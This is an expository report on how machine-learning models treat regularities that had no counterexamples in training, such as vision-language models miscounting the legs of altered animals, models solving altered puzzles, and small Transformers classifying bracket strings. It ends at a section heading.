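# How learned models treat regularities that never had counterexamples in training

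## What it means for a regularity to have no counterexamples

An unbroken regularity is a pattern that holds in every example a machine-learning model learns from, whether or not it holds in the world. Suppose a model learns to describe animals from a large set of photographs in which every dog has four legs. Someone then shows it a picture of a dog with five legs and asks how many legs the dog has. At least two rules fit every training photograph: count the legs in the picture, or recognize a dog and answer "four". The rules give different answers for the five-legged dog, but no training photograph shows one.

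Such an input is a conflict case, where following the regularity gives the wrong answer. The example is close to a real test. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) added a leg to images of familiar mammals, and five commercial models then counted the legs correctly 2.50% of the time. But those models learned from web data, which probably included a five-legged dog, so the result doesn't show what a model learns from a pattern that never fails in training. It might learn a law, nothing definite about the exception, or a strong expectation that a clear enough picture can overturn.

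### Basic terms

In machine-learning theory, training examples are treated as draws from a *training distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible example. In the dog set, an outdoor photograph might be three times as likely as an indoor one. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs with a probability above zero. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, a medical statistics paper, points out that a combination of patient characteristics can lie in the support and still be absent from the data by chance. Similarly, a greyhound on a sofa may be in the support of the dog distribution even if nobody happened to photograph one.

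*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then works at night. Some shifts stay inside the training support and others leave it. *Contextures* (2025), a work on how models learn representations, uses "subpopulation shift" for new data that cover only part of the old support (the same dogs, but only the indoor ones) and "domain generalization" for cases where the new data may include inputs from outside it. The five-legged dog is a case of domain generalization if the training distribution gave such dogs a probability of zero. Classical learning theory offers little help there. As Zhao describes it in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the theory concerns how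 large a sample must be before minimizing error on it yields nearly the best available rule for the whole distribution. An input with zero probability adds nothing to the average error over that distribution, so a rule can be the best available and still get every five-legged dog wrong.

*Out-of-distribution failure* is a loss of performance on inputs unlike those in training, as when a model that counts animals is right on 99% of ordinary photographs but only half of those taken at night. A shift in the inputs does not always cause failure. A model asked "Is this a dog?" may still answer correctly when the dog has five legs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains that performance drops when a model relies on features that were predictive in training but have become irrelevant or misleading. The label "out-of-distribution" also does not identify what changed. For agents that learn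 by trial and reward, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the starting state, the observations, the way the environment responds and the reward as separate possibilities.

A *cue* is a feature of the input that a model can use to predict the answer. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of ducks, which a network may recognize by the water behind them. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a training procedure prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well. A procedure that tends to settle on the water when the outline of the bird would have worked as well has an inductive bias toward backgrounds. Inductive bias matters because of *underspecification*, in which several rules fit the training data equally well but differ on new inputs. *Underspecification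 Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) found it in applications from medical imaging to language processing. The usual test, on examples held back at random from the same source, cannot distinguish such rules. In the paper's experiments, even changing the random seed altered how a model behaved on new kinds of input.

A model's *confidence* is the probability it gives to its own answer. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, so about nine in ten of the answers it gives at 0.9 confidence are right. Because calibration describes a whole collection of answers, a model can be well calibrated on ordinary dogs and still answer "four" with 0.99 confidence whenever it is asked to count the legs of a five-legged dog.

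### Three kinds of unbroken regularity

The simplest kind is an input that never varies. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of small greyscale images whose corners are always black, so a corner pixel has the value 0 in every training image. In a fully connected network, unit *j* of the first layer computes

φ(Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ),

where xᵢ is the value of pixel *i*, wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects the pixel to the unit, bⱼ is a constant and φ is a fixed function. If xᵢ is always 0, the product xᵢwᵢⱼ is 0 whatever the weight, and no training image bears on what the weight should be.

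*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) shows that the effect of noise in the corner pixel depends on the training method. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights drives the idle weight toward zero, so the network ignores the pixel when noise lights it up. A Bayesian network averages over many settings of the weights, each drawn according to its probability given the data and a prior (a starting distribution over weights). The data provide no information about the idle weight, so its distribution after training is exactly the prior. The lit pixel is therefore multiplied by a random weight, and the noise passes into the next layer. The same problem occurs with any fixed linear relation among the inputs, of which a dead pixel is a special case. All the networks tested did well on unaltered digits, but on digits altered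 by fog or brightness, one of the Bayesian convolutional networks did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinarily trained networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

Two cues that always agree in training pose a different problem, because the data bear on the answer but don't determine which cue matters. Scimeca and colleagues built such a case from images X(i, j) with colour *i* and shape *j*, each running from 1 to L. The training set contains only the "diagonal" images X(i, i), with label *i*, so a rule based on colour and a rule based on shape both score 100%. The off-diagonal images are the conflict cases. Tested on all combinations, a network that uses only colour will score 100% if colour determines the correct label and 1/L if shape does. With three classes and colour among the available cues, a simple feed-forward network and a vision transformer both scored close to 100%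 when colour determined the label and close to 33.3% when any other cue did. ResNet20 also favoured colour but relied somewhat on scale, shape and orientation.

A network can neglect a cue that it is able to learn. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), a small network trained on images containing both a symbol and a pattern scored 96% on the pattern alone and 33% on the symbol alone. The same kind of network scored 100% on symbols when it was trained only on symbols. Game-playing agents can face the same ambiguity, for example when the coin an agent should collect is always at the end of the level.

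Dogs have four legs, and this is always or almost always true. Facts like this link a kind of thing to a property. For example, the flag of the United States has thirteen stripes, and a son is younger than his biological father. Such facts usually still hold after training, whereas a link between colour and shape that an experimenter sets up holds only within the experiment. A model that relies on such a fact will therefore be right almost all the time, and often even when the picture is too dark to count anything. Relying on the fact causes errors only in conflict cases, where the picture contradicts it.

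### Why the counterexamples are missing

Some counterexamples are missing because they are impossible. Household surveys contain no son older than his biological father and no child under five with a doctorate. *Multiple Imputation and Synthetic Data Generation with the R package NPBayesImputeCat* (2020) calls these combinations structural zeros and distinguishes them from possible combinations that happen to be absent from a particular dataset.

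Some counterexamples are missing from training data only because they are rare. If a small share *p* of all dogs has five legs and a training set contains *n* independently chosen dogs, the probability that none of them has five legs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). If the rate were a hypothetical one in a million, a set of 100,000 dogs would contain no five-legged dog about 90% of the time, a set of a million about 37% of the time, and a set of three million about 5% of the time. A set of a million dogs that all have four legs is therefore good evidence that exceptions are rarer than about three in a million, but it does not show that they are impossible.

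Data collection can also exclude counterexamples. A dataset of dogs drawn from breeders' catalogues would lack five-legged dogs, however many existed and however large the catalogues were, because breeders do not advertise them. Collection can create patterns too. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink would be missing if the network were used to help make the diagnosis, because doctors would not yet have marked the lesions.

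Statisticians sometimes group exclusion with impossibility. *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data* (2026) lists deliberate exclusion during sampling alongside chemical and biological impossibility as sources of true absence. The difference matters for a learned model. An impossible case will never occur, so treating the regularity as a law does no harm. If the case is merely rare, the expected harm depends on how often it occurs and how serious each error is. An excluded case may occur every day once the model is used outside the setting where its data were gathered. Yet the training examples can be identical in all three situations, so a procedure that learns only from them cannot treat the situations differently. Telling them apart requires knowing how the data came about.

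### What "inviolable" could mean

The claim that a model treats a regularity as inviolable has at least three testable meanings.

In the plainest case, the model follows the regularity despite visible evidence against it. For example, when shown a clear photograph of a dog with five legs and asked how many legs it has, the model answers "four". A fair test needs a picture that a person would find easy, and a check that the model can count five objects in pictures without dogs. Otherwise, a wrong answer may show only that the model counts badly. The pattern of errors also helps, because a model that counts badly should sometimes answer "six".

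A stricter meaning is that the model gives the exception almost no probability, since the usual output layer of a classifier never assigns exactly zero. The tester also has to state what input the model received. If the model is asked in writing how many legs a dog has, a probability of one in a million for "five" may be an accurate forecast about dogs. But the same probability after the model is shown a sharp photograph of a five-legged dog means it has failed to respond to the evidence.

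In the strictest sense, a regularity has no counterexamples for a model if the model does not represent the exception at all, so that its internal activity is the same for a five-legged dog as for an otherwise identical dog with four legs. Researchers test for this by training a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two cases using the model's internal activity, or by altering that activity and seeing whether the model's answer changes. A successful probe shows that the activity differs, but a failed probe is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better probe might have succeeded.

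A model can meet one of these descriptions and fail another. If it assigns "four" a probability of 0.55 and "five" 0.44, it follows the regularity against the evidence but gives the exception nearly the same probability. It may also detect the extra leg but make too little use of it. For example, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) recovered some correct counts just by strengthening models' attention to the altered part of the image. Conversely, an ordinarily trained MNIST network whose weights on the corner pixels are zero has the same internal activity whether the corner is black or white, so it does not represent the exception at all. It still reads the digit correctly, because missing an exception causes errors only when the right answer depends on it, and the corner has no bearing on which digit it is.

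### Zero counts in web text

This assumes that the training data contain no counterexamples, which hardly anyone can establish for models that learn from web text. The web includes fiction, in which a dog can have any number of legs. It also includes news reports of real exceptions. *6-month-old puppy with 5 legs gets adopted* (ABC News) describes Bella, a dog born with five legs and taken in by a Wisconsin shelter, and *Five-legged puppy narrowly escapes freak show thanks to good Samaritan* (Los Angeles Times, 2009) describes another in North Carolina. There are also jokes, such as an old riddle that asks how many legs a dog has if you call its tail a leg. The expected answer is four, because calling a tail a leg does not make it one, but people online argue that the answer is five. A Washington Post article quoted in Hapgood's *If a Columnist Calls a Tail a Leg…* (2008) put the number of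 web pages crediting the line to Abraham Lincoln at about 11,000.

Searching the training text does not settle whether a regularity has counterexamples. A search for "five-legged dog" misses a dog described as having "an extra, malformed leg", and a search broad enough to catch every wording also returns false matches, such as tables, typing errors and dogs with five toes. Someone must then decide whether a riddle about a five-legged dog counts as a counterexample if its answer is that the dog has four legs. For a model that takes both text and images, the regularity might hold in every picture but have counterexamples in the captions. Most companies behind the largest models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it at all.

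*Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (2020) notes that neural networks learn shared patterns but can also memorize rare or irregular cases. A few overlooked exceptions could therefore matter, so a regularity with almost no counterexamples can't safely be treated as one with none.

The cleanest evidence comes from small synthetic experiments, in which the experimenter makes every example and knows how many counterexamples there are. Scimeca and colleagues used 2,949,120 images covering every combination of colour, shape, size, orientation and position, so they could withhold whichever combinations they chose. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) used images in which the probability that colour matched shape could be set anywhere from 0.1, where the two are unrelated, to 1, where no counterexample remains. Natural images are harder to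 control. When Scimeca and colleagues repeated their design with photographs of faces, age, gender and ethnicity together could not account for the networks' perfect score on the training combinations, so the networks must have used some further cue that nobody had labelled. But synthetic experiments are less like the systems people use, because a small network trained only on coloured shapes has no other knowledge that could weigh against the pattern, while a large language model has a great deal.

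### Three views

The research suggests three views of what a model does with a regularity that had no counterexamples in training. The first is that the model learns the regularity as a law and applies it even where the input plainly contradicts it. The second is that training leaves the exceptional case undecided, so inductive bias and chance determine the model's answer. The third is that the model learns a strong expectation that enough evidence can overturn. This grouping is the report's own, and most of the cited authors did not present their work as an answer to this question.

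## The view that models treat an unbroken regularity as a law

The evidence for this view comes from test cases that people find trivial, in which a familiar object has an unusual number of some part. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images in text, give the usual number often enough that the view is hard to dismiss.

### Counting the parts of altered objects

Alzahrani and colleagues released their CounterCount study in May 2026 and later revised it. They used an image generator to make a photorealistic picture of a familiar subject, then prompted the same generator to change the number of one part and keep the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. They checked every pair by hand and regenerated the ones that failed. The final set has 554 pairs covering 379 subjects, and includes a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels and a Japanese flag with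 two red circles.

For each image, the model received a question such as "How many legs does this parrot have?" and four possible answers. If the image showed a parrot with four legs, the options were two, three, four and five, so the model could always choose either the number in the picture or the usual number. Twenty-five people answered the same question about each image, with at most 25 seconds to look, and the majority answer was used as the human answer.

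People scored 98.9% on the ordinary images and 97.5% on the altered ones, while the 16 models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest model score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, behind two much smaller open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). A high score on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence that a model is counting, because a model could score just as well by recognizing the subject and ignoring its parts.

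When the models answered wrongly about an altered image, they chose the usual count 77% of the time. Each image had three wrong options, so random errors would have landed on the usual count about a third of the time. Across all altered images, the models chose the usual count 39.1% of the time and another wrong number 11.4% of the time. They did much the same when they had to supply a number themselves. Their mean accuracy was then 46.8%, and 39.3% of their answers were the usual count, so the list of options does not explain the pattern.

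The human participants first had to pass a ten-image trial that contained six altered images, so they knew that odd pictures might come up. The models had no such notice in the main test, so a fairer comparison uses models that were explicitly warned that some images were altered. Those models had a mean accuracy of 53.8%, while people who saw the same warning scored 97.8%, which still leaves a gap of 44 points. Some of the gap comes from taking a majority vote of the human answers, which hides individual mistakes, but a vote can't raise the score to nearly 98% on a task that most people find hard.

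The averages combine results that varied widely with the kind of change and the subject. When parts were missing, as with a three-legged dog, the models gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time, depending on how many were missing. When the object had extra parts, they gave the usual count only 22% to 36% of the time. Accuracy on altered images was 20% for crawling creatures such as spiders and 82% for housing, where a typical change gave a cottage three chimneys.

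### The earlier result and what has changed since

The results that first drew attention to this behaviour were much more extreme. The 2.50% score on five-legged mammals comes from a 2025 test by Vo and colleagues that used 91 animals, 68 mammals with a fifth leg and 23 birds with a third. The five commercial models averaged 2.12% across both groups, and 94.14% of their wrong answers were the animal's normal number of legs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got none of the altered animals right. All five models scored 100% on a check with unaltered pictures, so they could identify the subjects and give the usual counts.

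Rephrasing the question made little difference. The models also answered yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", about animals, logos, flags, board games and other subjects. They were always right about the original pictures but right about only 25.11% of the altered ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The errors were also stable. When Vo and colleagues ran two of the models five times on the same questions, about 93% of the answers matched the model's most common one. This behavior is close to what we would expect from models that treated the regularities as laws.

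Models in the 2026 study got about half of the altered images right, compared with 2.12% in the earlier study, but these scores are hard to compare. The two studies have no models in common, and the newer test includes many changes that are easier to see than an extra leg on a bird. Vo and colleagues later ran GPT-5 on their original test, which gives a better comparison. GPT-5 counted the pieces on altered chessboards correctly 84.72% of the time, a large improvement on the original five models' average of 26.25%. It hardly improved on animal legs, where it scored 4.76%.

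The most recent models in either study are GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from the summer of 2026. Alzahrani and colleagues tested them with reasoning switched off, so the scores may understate what the models can do with it on.

Model size has no consistent effect on how often models give the usual answer. In the 2025 study, larger open models gave it more often. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did so 52.56% of the time, and the 72-billion-parameter version did so 67.94% of the time. Vo and colleagues inferred that models with more knowledge are more biased by it. The 2026 study found the opposite trend in most model families, with Gemma-3 as the exception. More knowledge may strengthen the expectation, but larger models may also be better at using what is in the picture, and the balance could differ between families.

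### Contrary evidence that models encode but underuse

A model that answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged animal has may still encode the fifth leg internally. Vo and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model that joins an image encoder to a language model. They trained a probe on the encoder's output to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, and it was right 95.26% of the time. A probe on the last layer of the language model was right 89.08% of the time. The model's own answers were right 49.71% of the time, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

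If these probes measure what they appear to, the law view in its strictest sense is false for this model, because the exception is present in the model's internal activity up to the layer that produces the answer. This leaves the weaker claim that the model follows the regularity despite the evidence.

There are two reasons for caution. The probe was trained on 5,598 labelled pictures, and since the five-legged animals were made by editing, it may have learned to detect traces of the editing as well as the extra leg. The model also did poorly when the task had no familiar subject. It could tell four plain rectangles from five only 65.52% of the time, although a probe on its last layer was right every time. So this model has trouble answering correctly from a count it has encoded even when the subject has no usual number, and a familiar animal makes the problem worse.

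Alzahrani and colleagues studied the same question by measuring attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of a model's input contributes to the processing of another part. They measured the attention from the position that produces the answer to the image patches showing the counted part. In Qwen3-VL-8B, those patches received 35.2% more attention when the model answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly, and in Gemma-3-4B they received 19.6% more. This correlation doesn't show that the additional attention caused the correct answers, since an obvious extra head might both draw attention and be easy to count.

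They then changed the attention directly. The weight that a position gives to patch *j* is

Aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ),

where zⱼ is a score that the model computes for that patch. Adding log α to the score multiplies exp(zⱼ) by α, so the patch gets a larger share of the total. Alzahrani and colleagues set α to 2 or 3 for the patches showing the counted part, in the 5% to 10% of attention heads (the units that compute these weights) that already favoured that region most. In some runs, they also blocked those heads from the rest of the image.

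All 14 open-weight models improved, by an average of 3.3 points, with gains ranging from 0.90 points for Gemma-4-31B to 5.78 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Because the change adds nothing to the image, the improvement shows that some of the evidence for the right answer was already available to the models. But the gains are small, and even these figures are flattering, because the researchers reported the best of 12 settings for each model and relied on boxes that people had drawn around the relevant part of the image. Most of the errors remained even with that help.

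### Whether the models simply see badly

Poor perception is the main rival explanation. Proponents of the view usually reply that people find the pictures easy and that the models' errors cluster on one number.

The reply works well against the explanation that the model counts badly, since bad counting would scatter its mistakes. It works less well against the explanation that the model can't see the legs clearly and makes a sensible guess. People who glimpsed a dog through fog and had to say how many legs it had would say four, so their errors would cluster just as the models' errors do. Ordinary images can't separate these explanations either, because the sensible guess is correct for them.

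Some results suggest that perception also contributes. On altered images in CounterCount, accuracy fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Alzahrani and colleagues found no such decline on ordinary images, where knowing the usual count is enough.

The best evidence that poor perception does not fully explain the errors comes from models built to count. Moondream-2B has only 2 billion parameters, but its counting function has to list the location of each object it finds and give the length of the list as its answer. Vo and colleagues found that it counted the legs of altered animals correctly 74.36% of the time, on the same pictures that far larger commercial models failed on. The pictures therefore hold enough detail for a small model to use. Unlike the larger models, Moondream-2B cannot answer from the identity of the animal alone, because it has to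 locate every leg.

Hiding the context also improves accuracy. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their images, the five models' average accuracy over all seven kinds of subject rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the counted part, and accuracy rose by 4.3 points even though the subject was harder to recognize. This suggests that poor visual perception is not the models' only problem. However, leaving one region sharp also shows the model where to look, which could explain the gain.

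Models seem to recognize the subject from the picture more than from the wording of the question. The results in CounterCount hardly changed when the question referred to "this animal" instead of "this parrot".

### How far warnings and reasoning shift the answer

If a model treated a regularity as a strict law, warning it about exceptions would have no effect. The four main interventions in CounterCount all had modest effects in the same direction.

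| Intervention by Alzahrani and colleagues | Models tested | Change in accuracy on altered images | Change in share of usual counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the counted part | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Warning that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Reasoning before answering | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |
| Strengthening attention to the counted part | 14 | +3.3 points | −4.0 points |

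The models were warned that counts might be unrealistic and told to count only what they saw. Vo and colleagues had tried similar instructions a year earlier, with similar results. Telling models to ignore prior knowledge raised average accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70.

Much stronger hints had much larger effects, at least on one model. Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 one labelled picture of a four-legged animal and one of a five-legged animal before the test question, and its accuracy on legs rose from 9.52% to 25.27%. When they also described the labels as verified and said that the test animal had an unusual number of legs, accuracy reached 60.81%, so the added text could override what GPT-4.1 had learned about legs more often than not.

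The same hints had a stranger effect on o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. Its share of usual counts fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%, because it mostly gave other wrong numbers instead. This counts against the law view, since a model that miscounted only because of a rule should count correctly once it stops applying the rule. The result fits better with a model that strongly expects the usual number and is also bad at counting legs, a weakness the expectation normally hides.

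Reasoning has mixed effects on how accurately models answer questions about pictures. The gain of 3.8 points in the table comes from single runs of four open-weight models, two small and two large. For commercial models in the 2025 study, accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell as it got longer than that. Part of the problem was that the models rarely examined the image more closely. When o4-mini could zoom and crop, it did so for 29.66% of questions. It averaged 51.59% on those questions, against 25.08% on the whole set, but it chose when to use the tools, so the questions may have differed in other ways. On animal legs, it scored 8.33% even when it used the tools.

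### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

The same behaviour appears in tests where poor vision cannot explain the errors. The 2025 study came close to such a test with six classic optical illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. Vo and colleagues redrew such figures so that the well-known answer, in this case that the circles are the same size, became wrong. The models averaged 78.02% on the originals and 23.74% on the altered versions. Since these were yes-or-no questions, a score that far below 50% means that the models were mostly repeating the well-known answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was an exception and did better on the altered figures.

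Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made small edits to 97 well-known written puzzles so that each had an obvious answer. One puzzle concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to determine whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

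In the original puzzle, the chameleons cannot all become the same colour. Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. For one colour to take over, the other two must both reach zero, which is possible only if their starting numbers differ by a multiple of three. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of three. The edited version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

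All ten models did worse on the easy versions than on the hard ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 79.4% to 17.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and o3, the least affected, from 87.6% to 74.2%. The written solutions show that recall was a cause. For about a fifth of the easy puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution nearly identical to that of the original puzzle. Recall did not always lead to a wrong answer. On the edited chameleon puzzle, o1 set up the standard argument about remainders, found that it no longer ruled out all the chameleons becoming one colour, and correctly answered yes without mentioning that the two equal groups could pair off.

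A model might fail an easy puzzle for reasons other than its familiar wording, so Malek and colleagues also ran a control. They took 64 puzzles with short answers and changed the story in the easy versions while keeping the logic the same. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. All nine models tested did better on the reworded puzzles, by 5 to 19 percentage points. GPT-4o went from 33% to 52%. The familiar wording therefore caused some of the errors.

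The pull of the stock answer did not cause most of the failures, however. The reasoning model o1 solved 50% of the easy puzzles in their familiar wording and only 59% in the new wording. On this set, o3 did no worse on the easy versions (75%) than on the originals (73%), and it scored 80% on the reworded ones, a gain of about three puzzles. The pull of the stock answer was already weak in o3, one of the strongest models of 2025.

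Altered puzzles can also test whether a model follows a condition stated in the question. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changed a famous problem about breeding rabbits, whose numbers grow as the Fibonacci sequence, by making the first pair "permanently infertile". The number of rabbits then never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted the phrase as "temporarily infertile" and produced the Fibonacci sequence anyway. Another question included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs), and the model treated the statement as a typo.

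Reasoning often made this worse, but not always. On 80 altered puzzles, Qwen3-32B scored 67.66% without reasoning and 37.19% with it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73.28% to 52.81%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66% either way, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B did better than the non-reasoning model it was paired with.

Jang and colleagues' results parallel those from the probes of leg counting. They used another language model to judge whether the early part of each solution reflected the conditions in the question. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, the early part did so 96.33% of the time, but only 37.19% of the answers were right. The solutions usually reflected the condition at first and then departed from it. Telling the model to follow the question as written helped only in part. On altered competition problems, this raised its accuracy from 29.60% to between 36.03% and 42.65%,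 depending on the wording of the prompt. Its accuracy on the original problems was 72.79%.

Still, departing from the text is not always a mistake. People who post famous puzzles online do make slips, so a reader who finds one strange word in a familiar problem may have good reason to suspect an error. Jang and colleagues accept that this suspicion is not inherently incorrect. A model that corrects an apparent typing error is estimating how likely the odd condition is to be intended, which is different from assuming that the original puzzle can never change. This defence is weaker for the photographs, since a clear picture of a fifth leg contains no wording to correct.

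### Regularities that are only nearly unbroken

All this evidence comes from models trained on web data, which probably included some counterexamples, such as photographs of three-legged dogs. A supporter of the law view can argue that if a model follows a regularity despite exceptions in its training data, it should follow one even more firmly when the data contains no exceptions.

That argument depends on the assumption that models follow a regularity more strictly when its exceptions are rarer, and the CounterCount results give this mixed support. Spiders almost always have eight legs, while houses vary in their number of chimneys. Consistent with the assumption, the models gave the usual count for 73% of altered crawling creatures but only 9% of altered housing. The results for flags don't fit, because the models were right about 78% of the altered flags even though the design of a national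 flag is fixed.

The difference between missing and extra parts also does not fit this view. Injury and amputation make three-legged dogs far more common than five-legged ones, so training data should contain more counterexamples with a missing leg. If the number of counterexamples determined performance, models should do better with missing parts, but across all subjects they did much worse. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook than an added one. The same idea could explain the results for flags, because a second red circle on a white field is easier to notice than a missing spider's leg. How visible an exception is may matter more here than how rare it was in training.

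Vo and colleagues also tested a regularity that no model could have learned beforehand. They drew new grids in which the number of circles or tally marks in a cell rose steadily from the edge to the centre, then altered a single cell. The five models counted the marks in that cell correctly 22.44% of the time, and 56.02% of their wrong answers were the number that would have fit the surrounding pattern. Models can report a pattern instead of what they are shown even when the pattern is new to them and the image contains a counterexample, so the same behaviour with dogs and spiders is not enough to show that an absence of counterexamples in training caused it.

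## The view that training leaves the exceptional case undecided

Training can test a rule only by its answers on the training examples. If two rules give the same answers on all of them, more data of the same kind can't favour one over the other. When the rules disagree about a new case, the model's answer must then depend on something else, such as the size of the network, a penalty on large weights, the random starting weights or the order of the examples. On this view, a model that answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has has not learned that dogs cannot have five legs. Its training produced one of several rules that fit the examples, and a slightly different training run might have produced another.

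### A forecast that early data cannot settle

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a standard model of an epidemic. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible to the disease. This holds in all the early data and later stops holding. If N is the size of the population, S the number of susceptible people, I the number of infected people, β the rate of transmission and D the number of days a person stays infectious, the number of infections changes at the rate

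dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D.

While S/N is close to 1, the right-hand side is roughly (β − 1/D)I, so infections grow exponentially and the data determine only the difference β − 1/D. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives the same growth rate, 0.2 per day, as a transmission rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. But about 30% of the population is infected at once at the peak in the first case, compared with about 4.5% in the second.

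In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, some pairs of parameter values fitted the early infections identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start. None of the fitted models assumes that everyone stays susceptible, since each includes the equation for the decline in susceptibility, but the early data don't show how that decline will go.

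### Counting brackets or nesting them

The same problem can arise when a neural network classifies strings of brackets. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to label such strings true or false, using data that fit two rules perfectly. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

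Every properly nested string has equal counts, but some strings with equal counts are badly nested. The string `())(` has two brackets of each kind, so it is true under the counting rule. Its running total of opening minus closing brackets goes 1, 0, −1, 0, and the −1 makes it false under the nesting rule. Li and colleagues kept all such conflict strings out of the training data. They trained the networks on 200,000 different strings, half of which satisfied both rules and half neither, using each string five times. They then tested the networks on 1,000 conflict strings. They scored "false" as correct, so a network that only counted would get 0% and one that followed the nesting rule would get 100%.

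The researchers trained 270 Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They varied the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads per layer (two or four), and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training (three settings). They ran each of the 18 combinations 15 times, with five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind they had trained on.

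Sixty-six of the networks labelled all 1,000 conflict strings true, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 labelled at least 90% of them false, as the nesting rule requires, though only three labelled every string false. When Li and colleagues plotted the networks by their outputs, they saw one cluster near each rule and a third cluster that followed a cruder heuristic. They took this as support for the idea that networks either follow a rule or don't, with little in between. But only 53% of the networks settled at a score of at most 20% or at least 80% before the end of training. Many of the others gave a mixture of answers that neither rule describes, so training can leave a network with no consistent rule for the exception.

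The number of layers had a large effect. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, and 61 of the 66 perfect counters had one layer. Most two-layer networks came close to nesting, with scores around 90%, and only 2% leaned towards counting. Three-layer networks showed almost every kind of behaviour. Weight decay made networks of the same depth behave more alike, but it favoured counting in one- and three-layer networks and nesting in two-layer networks. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

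The score on conflict strings also depended on chance. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the examples, often moved it by 10 percentage points or more. In the most extreme cases it moved by over 90 points, so two networks with the same design and the same training strings gave opposite answers to almost every conflict string. Networks that ended up near the nesting rule often settled there long after they had reached 99% on ordinary strings, so stopping training as soon as the ordinary score levelled off could have led to a different rule.

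### An early habit that returns on new strings

About a dozen of the one-layer networks followed neither rule on the conflict strings. They answered "true" if the string began with an opening bracket and "false" otherwise, so they labelled `())(` true and `))((` false. About 55% of the conflict strings begin with a closing bracket, so these networks scored about 55%.

This method would have mislabelled a quarter of the training data, because half of the false strings there begin with an opening bracket. Yet these networks scored above 99% on strings of that kind, so they used a better method on familiar strings and the crude one only on new ones.

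Li and colleagues suggest that the habit is left over from early in training. Checking the first bracket helps early on because no properly nested string can begin with a closing bracket. The network later learns to suppress the habit on the training strings, but no training example requires it to do so on other strings. Consistent with this, many one-layer networks seemed to go through a phase partway through training when they classified conflict strings by the first bracket. The habit also lasted to the end of training only in networks trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded circuits. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the networks' outputs, not from the leftover circuit.

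These networks are hard to reconcile with the law view. On the new cases, they applied a rule that had many counterexamples in the training data instead of extending a regularity that had none, and the ordinary test did not reveal this.

### What attention patterns predict

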